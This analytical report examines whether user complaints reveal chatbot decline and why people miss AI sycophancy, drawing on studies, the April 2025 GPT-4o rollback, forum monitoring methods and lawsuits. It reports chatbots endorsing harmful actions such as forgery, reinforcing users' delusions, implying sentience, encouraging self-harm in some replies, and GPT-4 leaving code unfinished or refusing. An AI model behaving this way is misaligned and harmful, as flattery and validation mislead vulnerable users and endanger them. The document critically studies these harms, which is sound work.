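By July 2023, many enthusiasts had become convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse in general. That month, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models on several tasks, and GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from about 97% to under 3%.

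A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The critics also tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". If an update switches a model from always saying "prime" to always saying "composite", its score on a test made up only of primes falls from 100% to 0%, although it could never tell the two apart. The critics concluded that all the versions were about equally bad at the task.

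The critique also questioned the programming result. Chen and colleagues had checked whether the model's output would run exactly as written, but not whether the program was correct. The June version had begun to add explanatory text around its code, so its output failed the test even if the code was right.

It is harder to say whether the March version could recognize primes at all. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. In one answer they cite, about 19,997, the model listed the possible divisors and said none worked. The critics cite the same number as an example of a model that only pretends to check, since it showed no divisions. Chen and colleagues also note that the March version correctly recognized composite numbers divisible by 2 or 5, but the critics had deliberately left out composites with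 such small factors. The March version may therefore have had some skill with easy numbers and guessed at the rest.

The complaints had a basis, because GPT-4's behavior had changed. Software that expected bare code from it would no longer work, even if the model's abilities were intact. But the study did not show that GPT-4 had become less capable, or claim that OpenAI had weakened it on purpose. James Zou, a co-author, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

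### How an unchanged model produces complaints

Chance alone can convince some people that a chatbot has deteriorated. Suppose it fails one programming task in ten, and a million programmers each give it five tasks a day. The probability that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so about ten people a day see it fail every task. They may report this honestly and carefully even though the model has not changed.

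The number of absurd replies online also depends on how readily people post them. Suppose 500 million people get ten replies a week each, and one reply in five million is absurd. An unchanged model produces 1,000 absurd replies a week. If people post one in ten of them, 100 screenshots appear, and chance typically moves that number by about ten either way. If a popular thread encourages people to post one in five, the number doubles to 200 without any change in the model.

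Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, measured how much GPT-4o's performance varies when its version stays the same. They gave it the same physics question every three hours for almost three months, collecting ten answers each time. The scores showed no significant upward or downward trend. The overall average was 0.63 out of 1, but the average for a set of ten answers could easily be 0.55 in the morning and 0.71 in the evening.

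Tschisgale and Wulff attribute about 20% of this variation to daily and weekly rhythms, which would support the popular belief that chatbots are worse at certain times. But their figures are much better evidence that scores vary than that they vary with the time of day or week. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so if they varied only by chance, averages of ten scores should have a standard deviation of about 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The observed value was 0.083, which leaves little variation for rhythms to account for. They also tested nearly 90 frequencies against a 5% threshold without correcting for the number of tests. They found six peaks, when four or five would be expected by chance.

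Users' expectations also change. In July 2023, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off than that the model had become weaker. Users may also give a chatbot harder work. If it succeeds at 95% of emails and 70% of spreadsheets, someone who switches from emails to spreadsheets will see it fail six times as often.

Some complaints are normal. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied Reddit posts about chatbots from October 2022 to December 2025 and classified 38% as negative and 20% as positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% to 46%. Rising expectations could explain this, but so could new reasons to complain or a change in who was posting. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, even though that period included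 the confirmed faults of August and September. General user sentiment is therefore a poor guide to whether a product is working properly in a given month.

Selection and imitation also make user reports less reliable. A user who tries a prompt ten times may post only the worst reply. After reading that ChatGPT is lazy, another may notice a short answer they would have ignored a week earlier, and their post then looks like independent confirmation. The popular explanation can spread in the same way, since any brief reply in December seemed to fit the winter break idea once people had heard of it.

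### What set the confirmed alarms apart

| Alarm | What users described | What the company or outsiders established | Time to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 "getting worse", 2023 | General decline | Changed behavior, no proven loss of ability | About two months, from outsiders |
| GPT-4 "laziness", 2023 | Unfinished code, refusals | A fault that OpenAI accepted | No cause given |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Praise for absurd or dangerous plans | A faulty update | About a week |
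| Grok, May 2025 | Political remarks in unrelated replies | A changed system prompt | About two days |
| Claude, August 2025 | General decline, some stray characters | Three infrastructure faults | About six weeks |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Forgetfulness, hasty edits | Three product changes | About seven weeks |

Most of the confirmed alarms described a specific behavior that other people could look for, and the most conspicuous faults were explained fastest. The August complaints about Claude are an important exception, because many were vague and contradictory but still correct. They differed from ordinary grumbling mainly by becoming more frequent for weeks. All four confirmed cases also coincided with a change that the company had made. This is probably the best sign of a true alarm, but users often don't know what the company changed or when.

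When users report that a chatbot has gotten worse, favorable internal tests are weak evidence that they are wrong, since Anthropic's evaluations missed both Claude problems. Users' theories about the cause don't help much in judging whether they are right, either. In 2023 and again in 2026, people suspected the company behind the chatbot of saving money or computing power, and the suspicion was about as common when nobody could demonstrate a decline as when there was one.

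A company's assurance that it has not updated the model doesn't prove that the chatbot is unchanged. In both Claude cases, the model had stayed the same but the servers, settings or instructions around it had changed. OpenAI's December 2023 statement that it had not updated GPT-4 since 11 November could therefore have been true even if users were getting worse answers.

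## Why do people miss flattery aimed at themselves?

Most of the faults behind these alarms, such as unfinished code and stray Thai characters, annoyed the people who ran into them. Users are less likely to report flattery, because they may enjoy it and see nothing wrong. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 examined how people react to more and less sycophantic chatbots. The results conflict on how much people like flattery, but they give good reason to think that users often fail to recognize it.

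### What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Four models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other seven were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another 2,000 were posts about personal conflicts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, all by writers the forum had judged to be wrong. On average, the models endorsed these writers' actions 51% of the time and the harmful actions 47% of the time.

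These rates count only replies with a clear verdict, which most replies apparently lacked. The median model gave a clear verdict on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a 47% endorsement rate comes to about 670 endorsements, or roughly one statement in ten. That is still a lot of support for forgery and deception, but much less than if the model had endorsed 47% of all the statements.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some had a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial products do, and the others had one that disapproved. Afterward, participants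 rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares the endorsing replies with the disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
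| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which were closest to ordinary use. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing replies.

Participants rated replies that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source of those replies more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described the endorsing chatbot as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Participants trusted the same reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. General suspicion of chatbots therefore seems to offer little protection against flattery.

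The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often. A user would have to notice that this perspective was missing from a sympathetic reply to detect the bias, which is harder than spotting a false statement.

The experiments do not show how many people noticed the flattery. Someone can see that a chatbot is taking their side and still be grateful for the support. Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The endorsing chatbot may have made people stubborn, or the disapproving one may have made them more conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as endorsement, but a group that didn't use a chatbot would have helped. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have deserved the chatbot's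 support. The researchers measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, so we don't know how long the effects lasted.

### Do people want more flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave each of 1,510 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to invest some money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning.

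The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention arguments that supported the user's leaning than other arguments. But talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than deciding alone did. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. The more sycophantic version favored supporting arguments by 59 points and weakened this moderating effect, but it did not make choices significantly more polarized than having no chatbot. Participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, and there is weak evidence that they were slightly less likely to ask for it again.

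The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared support with disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with stronger flattery. The stakes also differed, since a person who has quarreled with a friend may badly want to hear that they behaved well, but few people need such comfort about a tax estimate.

A third study, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), supports this explanation. In it, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One was ordinary, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Participants rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness on average, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with the accurate version than with any other. But their ratings of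 the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones did not differ significantly.

These versions behaved very differently in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers. The accurate version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Participants may not have seen so large a difference, because they discussed questions like whether to ban single-use plastics, which have no correct answer for a chatbot to abandon. With only about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences in the ratings.

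Naveed and Fain do not know whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. Either way, if people get annoyed when a chatbot contradicts them but don't mind when it agrees a little too much, their complaints in user audits will tend to push a company toward sycophancy. The company's own ratings and A/B tests can push it in the same direction, as they did in April 2025.

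### Do people notice it?

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people notice sycophancy. They had 24 students new to machine learning fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other tended to correct them. The researchers designed both to behave alike when a student was right, so that extravagant praise would not reveal which one was sycophantic.

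Students performed worse with the sycophantic chatbot and spent more time following bad advice, but they rated it about as helpful, reliable and enjoyable as the other chatbot. When an interviewer asked what differences they had noticed, only seven of the 24 described one related to sycophancy. Twelve said they had noticed none, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation.

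Some students noticed a difference but blamed themselves for it. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their questions were uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked an open question. This is a reasonable guess for a beginner, but students who believe it won't complain about the chatbot.

Half of the students could describe real chatbots contradicting themselves to agree with the user, but eight of these 12 students did not identify the problem in the experiment. The sample is small, and each student used the two chatbots on different programs, which made the chatbots harder to compare. Still, knowing that chatbots flatter people does not seem to be enough to notice when one is doing it.

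People notice flattery more easily when the praise is obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or stayed neutral in tone, and either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides. Among people who received praise, the chatbot that also adopted their opinion seemed less authentic (an average of 3.55 out of 7) than the balanced one (4.03). When the tone was neutral, the chatbot that adopted their opinion seemed more authentic (4.09) than the balanced one (3.71). The differences are modest, but they suggest that a chatbot that agrees without praise can seem like an honest adviser, while praise and agreement together arouse suspicion.

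A chatbot can reinforce a user's mistake without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about number sequences, which was that every number had to be even. Someone who guessed that each number must be two higher than the last might receive 8, 10, 12, which fits the real rule but also seems to support the wrong guess. An ordinary chatbot tended to give such examples, much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess. When people received random examples of the rule instead, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used the ordinary chatbot. Checking each reply for errors would not have helped the people who missed the rule while using the ordinary chatbot, because the problem was in which examples it chose.

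### From a flattering reply to a public post

A user who could contribute to an audit has to meet the behavior, notice it, blame the chatbot for it and publish it. If N people use the chatbot, the expected number of people who post is

N × P(meet) × P(notice) × P(blame) × P(publish),

where each probability applies only to people who got through the previous step. Since the probabilities multiply, one very small one is enough to keep a common problem out of sight.

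The table works through two invented cases for a chatbot with 500 million users. It combines noticing the behavior and blaming the chatbot into one step to keep the table short.

| Step | Gross flattery | Subtle harmful validation |
|---|---|---|
| Meet it | 20%, or 100 million people | 0.05%, or 250,000 people |
| Notice it and blame the chatbot | 5%, or 5 million | 1%, or 2,500 |
| Post about it | 1%, or 50,000 | 1%, or 25 |

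The gross flattery reaches 400 times as many people but produces 2,000 times as many posts, because people are also more likely to notice it. If the 25 posts about harmful validation are spread over a month, about six appear each week. In the earlier example of a chatbot that had not changed, the number of absurd screenshots varied by more than that from week to week by chance.

More severe harm leads to more posts only if it makes people more likely to notice the flattery or post about it. Sometimes it does. For example, a person who loses a friend after following a chatbot's advice may eventually reread the conversation. But Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement made people more certain they were right, so the people the chatbot misled most may be the least likely to suspect it.

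Users who notice flattery don't always complain about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in only about 9% of them. Some users defended the behavior, and a few compared it to established methods in psychotherapy.

The probabilities can also change as people talk to each other. If a popular thread prompts others to check their own chats and triples the share who notice gross flattery, the 50,000 posts become 150,000. Twenty-five scattered posts are unlikely to lead to such a thread, so publicity tends to widen the gap between the two cases.

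### Why was April 2025 an exception?

The GPT-4o update went through every step within days, perhaps because the change was sudden and crude, so users could compare the new replies with the ones they remembered. If the same flattery had built up over a year, they might have gotten used to it.

This fits some of the evidence. Several people who complained in April 2025 described how ChatGPT used to behave. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could compare the ordinary chatbot with the more sycophantic one because they each used both, and they liked the more sycophantic one less.

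But a baseline alone is not enough. Bo and colleagues gave every student two chatbots to compare, and most still missed the sycophancy. People who do notice a difference may prefer the flattering version. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

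OpenAI's A/B test is even stronger evidence against the simple version of the explanation. Many users in that test had presumably used the old model and then received the new one without warning, as everyone else did later, and they preferred the new one. Some users had also complained about ChatGPT's flattery before the April rollout, so not everyone needed a sudden change to notice it.

The crudeness of the flattery seems to matter more than its suddenness. Sun and Wang's results suggest that people grow suspicious when praise and agreement come together, and the April model gave plenty of both. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for rating chatbots, similarly found that people associated an excited manner, but not an obsequious one, with good qualities in a chatbot.

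Many of the best-known examples also came from people who had little reason to believe the flattery. The user who asked about the novelty gift was joking, and the one who described radio signals in the walls was pretending to have delusions, so both could read the chatbot's praise almost as an outsider would. The complaint about relationship advice came from a friend of the user receiving the advice.

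The sudden change probably helped people connect the flattery to an update and complain all at once. To test how much suddenness matters, researchers could make a chatbot more sycophantic overnight for one group and over several months for another, then compare how many people in each group object. If people notice flattery by comparing a chatbot with its recent behavior, the gradual group should complain much less, even though both groups end up with the same chatbot.

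### Can other people notice for the user?

Friends, relatives and clinicians may notice flattery that the user misses, because they have no stake in the praise and may know things about the user's life that the chatbot hasn't heard. Outsiders can be good at this. Readers of r/AmITheAsshole had only the writer's side, as the models did, and still concluded that the writer was wrong. But Cheng and colleagues selected these cases because readers had reached that verdict, so many real conflicts will be harder to judge.

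Outsiders rarely see a user's conversation with a chatbot. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) compares AI sycophancy to a "private mirror". Human flattery often has an audience that can ridicule it, but a chatbot's flattery usually doesn't. Other people may still feel the effects. If someone decides not to apologize after talking to a chatbot, the friend waiting for an apology knows that something is wrong but may not know that a chatbot was involved.

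A bystander needs the whole conversation to judge the chatbot. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested two ChatGPT models in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another language model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. Conversations with almost the same overall level of a behavior could develop very differently from turn to turn. In the chat interface, GPT-4o's suggestions to seek outside help peaked at the fourth turn, so someone who read only the opening would think the chatbot was more careful than it was later.

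Even readers with full access disagree. Two research assistants graded every reply in these conversations for eight behaviors, including sycophancy, and their grades for individual replies had a correlation of only 0.41 (1 would be perfect agreement). If other readers agreed about as much, a standard formula suggests that averaging the grades of about six of them would give a reliability of 0.8. One worried relative can therefore easily misjudge a reply, especially a borderline one.

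As with a screenshot, the user's custom instructions and the chatbot's stored memories matter. If the conversation is about a quarrel, a reader would also need the other person's account. Without it, the reader may be able to tell that the chatbot was one-sided, but not whether it was wrong. Clinicians can ask patients to bring in conversations, and can judge better than most people whether the advice was dangerous. But confidentiality will usually keep them from sharing what they find with other users.

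All of this depends on users agreeing to share their conversations, and people who see nothing wrong with a conversation have little reason to show it to anyone. Suppose 2% of the 250,000 people who receive harmful validation each show the conversation to one other person. If 20% of those readers recognize the problem and 1% of those who recognize it post about it, they add 10 posts to the users' original 25. The readers are 20 times as likely as the users to recognize the problem, but they add fewer than half as many posts because so few conversations are shared.

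## What did the April outcry leave unseen?

Most complaints in April 2025 were about replies that looked ridiculous or alarming in a screenshot. By then, some people had been turning to GPT-4o for emotional support or company for almost a year. Their conversations were private, and many of these users were happy with the replies they got. Outsiders have learned about them from donated chat logs, estimates by OpenAI, lawsuits, and Reddit posts that researchers later analyzed in bulk.

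### A trend in ordinary posts

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT did. The posts come from 89,346 people, most of whom posted only once.

The researchers drew their themes from the posts rather than choosing them in advance. They used software to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network, to find 128 recurring themes and describe each post with only four of them. A language model read sample posts and named each theme. The researchers set aside 42 themes that were too generic, too rare, or about images and product releases. For the other 86, the language model labeled every post three times, and the researchers kept the majority label. This gave them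 the daily share of posts about each theme.

To find when a trend changed, they fitted connected straight lines to each feature's share and allowed the slope to change only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. They repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and accepted a turning point only if it appeared in at least half of them.

Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The two groups of posts were largely separate, with 2,253 about therapy, 2,926 about companionship and only 364 about both.

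The date of the turning point is only approximate. The neighboring dates on the list were 10 January and 30 July 2024, so the method could easily have dated a rise that began in April or June to 13 May. OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, which might have encouraged attachment. Dai and colleagues do not claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the rise. The peak in April 2025 is weak evidence about the update that OpenAI withdrew, because that version was in general use only for the last few days of the month.

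One in five posts about therapy told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Only 1.0% mentioned a recent drop in quality, a third of the usual rate, so someone searching the forum for faults in ChatGPT would have had little reason to look at these posts. Posts about companionship mentioned such a drop more often than usual (6.6%), which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that these users were more sensitive to changes in the model.

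The study, in turn, captured little of the outcry. None of its 128 features has flattery or sycophancy in its name, although many of the April complaints appeared on Reddit. A few days of complaints are probably too small a share of three years of posts to form their own feature.

### Who knew about the trend?

An appendix to the study reconstructs what was public at each stage. In August 2024, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o included a short section on emotional reliance, which mentioned users' language suggesting they might be forming a bond with the model. Late that year, newspapers wrote about chatbots as therapists, mostly through individual stories. In March 2025, OpenAI published a four-week randomized trial of how design choices affect users' emotional responses. The earliest report Dai and colleagues found of psychosis linked to ChatGPT appeared in Rolling Stone in May 2025,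 after the rollback. In August 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" mental health and personal use "for the past year or so".

If Altman was right, OpenAI was already watching this kind of use about eight months before the April update, so it needed an outside warning less than the public did. Outsiders knew that some people confided in ChatGPT but had no data on how fast this was growing.

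### A test that can be checked every day

A trend is easier to find after it has run for three years than while it is starting. Someone who monitors a forum also has to check it repeatedly, and each check can produce a false alarm. Suppose an analyst runs an ordinary statistical test on each month's new posts and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm each time. Even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

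An anytime-valid test avoids this problem. The analyst can check it after every new observation, for as long as they like, without raising its stated rate of false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of posts on a forum used to be about therapy and that the analyst suspects the share is now 4%. The evidence starts at 1. A post about therapy is twice as likely if the analyst is right, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.04/0.02, or 2. Any other post is slightly less likely, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If 12 of the next 300 posts are about therapy, the total is

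2¹² × (0.96/0.98)²⁸⁸ ≈ 10.8.

This passes a threshold of 10, which corresponds to a 10% error rate. If only six of the 300 posts had been about therapy, as expected at the old rate, the evidence would have dropped to about 0.15.

The threshold works because, if the true rate is still 2%, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. Such a gambler, starting with $1, has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $10, however long they play. If the chance were higher, they could stop at $10 and come out ahead on average, so the bets would not be fair.

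Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method called PuLSE from tests of this kind. One test checks whether the current list of features still describes new posts well. If it doesn't, the software learns a new list from all the posts so far. On the r/ChatGPT data this happened three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. Other tests check whether features chosen by a person have grown to more than 5% above their past average. These tests adjust the size of the bet as the data come in, so they don't need a guess like the 4% in the example.

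With the list from April 2024, PuLSE would have raised an alert on 29 October 2024 about people relying on AI as a therapist or confidant, six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. This date assumes that someone was tracking three features at once, which divides the 10% error rate among them and raises each feature's threshold from 10 to 30. The alert would have come on 20 October if they were tracking only one feature, and in mid-December if they were tracking 64.

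Tracking more features delays the alert so little because the evidence grows exponentially. In the invented example, if a steady 4% of posts are about therapy, the evidence takes about 290 posts on average to reach 10 and about 430 to reach 30. Reaching 640, the threshold for 64 features, takes about 815 posts, less than three times as many as reaching 10.

The alert would still have come more than five months after GPT-4o's release, partly because the rise was gradual and partly because the test is slow with rare topics. The test treats each day's share of posts as a single observation and limits the size of the bet. If the share rises by two percentage points, the evidence can grow by at most about 2% a day, so it takes at least 172 days to reach 30. The example's post-by-post test would take about four days at the forum's typical volume, though it would also be slower if the rise were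 gradual. A version of PuLSE designed for rare topics could probably have given an earlier warning.

### How much would the alert have been worth?

The October date is close to a best case, because the researchers knew which features would matter. A feature about using ChatGPT as a therapist was already on the first list, from March 2023, but tests based on it never raised an alert, even when it was the only one tracked. Dai and colleagues think it didn't describe later posts well enough. The closest feature on the second list, about medical and psychological advice, would have raised an alert in January or February 2025 with three features tracked. A feature about gratitude toward ChatGPT would have raised one in November 2024, but the researchers doubt that anyone would have thought to track it.

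The forum's posters are also a skewed sample of ChatGPT users. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and the people who rely most on ChatGPT for company may not post there.

Above all, posts measure what people find worth discussing. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of the forum over the three years, and Dai and colleagues suggest that this use had become routine. More posts about therapy could mean that more people were using ChatGPT this way, or that they had become more willing to talk about it. One of the newspaper articles the researchers cite, a Washington Post piece on AI therapy, appeared four days before the alert. The limit on false alarms doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because it applies only to changes in the posts, whatever caused them.

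An alert also doesn't show whether a chatbot is helping or harming its users. Some of the people who described ChatGPT as patient and understanding may have been right that it helped them. In October 2024, the alert would have been a good reason to look into these conversations, but it could not have shown what was happening in them.

### Inside the conversations of 19 people

In a delusional spiral, user and chatbot reinforce a false belief step by step over a long conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, collected through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organization. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the chats and GPT-5 for 11.8%, but the researchers could not identify the model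 for nine participants.

They wrote definitions of 28 behaviors and used Google's Gemini model to check every message for them. On a sample of 560, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9% of the time. The readers agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

About half of the logs involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved whether the AI was sentient. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages, and called one idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". It implied that it was sentient or had feelings in 21.2% of its messages.

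The paper puts sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are hard to compare with other measures of sycophancy because they count replies that only summarize what the user has said, which a good listener also does.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection from the chatbot may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring up romance. Moore and colleagues call for studies that could distinguish between these explanations.

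Researchers checked the messages about suicide and violence by hand. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of them, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In another 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about others, which the chatbot discouraged in only 16.7% of cases. The paper says in two places that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but elsewhere gives 17%, which may have been confused with the figure for discouragement. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

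These logs cannot show how common such conversations are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group and no medical records, so it is unclear how many participants would have become delusional without a chatbot. But the logs are much stronger evidence of how the conversations went than a screenshot is, because they cover thousands of exchanges in context. Journalists had also corroborated some of the real-life events described in the logs.

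The April update cannot explain most of what the study found. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months, while the withdrawn version was in general use for less than a week. The logs with GPT-5, released in August 2025, also contain sycophancy and delusions, though there are too few to compare it with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 677 test histories and found that current chatbots still showed similar behavior.

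Themes from these logs had also been spreading on r/ChatGPT. If it had tracked three features, PuLSE would have raised alerts about AI consciousness in February 2025 and about spirituality and metaphysics in the first half of April, shortly before the outcry.

### How many people are affected?

Only OpenAI can search all of ChatGPT's conversations. In October 2025, it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated the percentage of users who show signs of a crisis in a given week. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

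| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that these are rough estimates and that the groups overlap. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* gives a total of 2.4 million for the last two groups, but this counts anyone in both twice.

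Small errors matter a great deal when measuring something so rare. Suppose only 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's method finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would still report 0.07%, and five out of seven people flagged would be false alarms. The method could also miss people. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

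Even accurate figures on users in crisis would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Some of those users would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the conversations helpful. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without ChatGPT or with a less agreeable version of it.

Little emotional attachment to ChatGPT seems to be reported on public forums. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people were affected in one week, whereas r/ChatGPT received 2,926 posts about attachment or companionship in three years, fewer than three a day. Affected users often see nothing to report. The definitions also differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

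### The lawsuits

Lawsuits have made some of these private conversations public. They can contain far more detail than a Reddit post, but a complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which passages to quote. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), published on 1 December, describes families who did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

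Two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court brought together cases from Los Angeles and San Francisco in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that there were 12 cases at that point and that the judge put them on hold until a trial judge could take over. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has said it will handle the litigation with care, transparency and respect.

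Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims echo earlier ones against Meta. The similarities between the suits are therefore not the result of eight independent investigations. The suits also cover much more than GPT-4o. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more private suits.

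Courts have made procedural rulings, which decide how a case proceeds, not whether its claims are true. One concerns the deaths of Suzanne Adams, 83, of Connecticut, and her son, who police say killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reports. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a separate suit over the same deaths to proceed alongside the one in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026).

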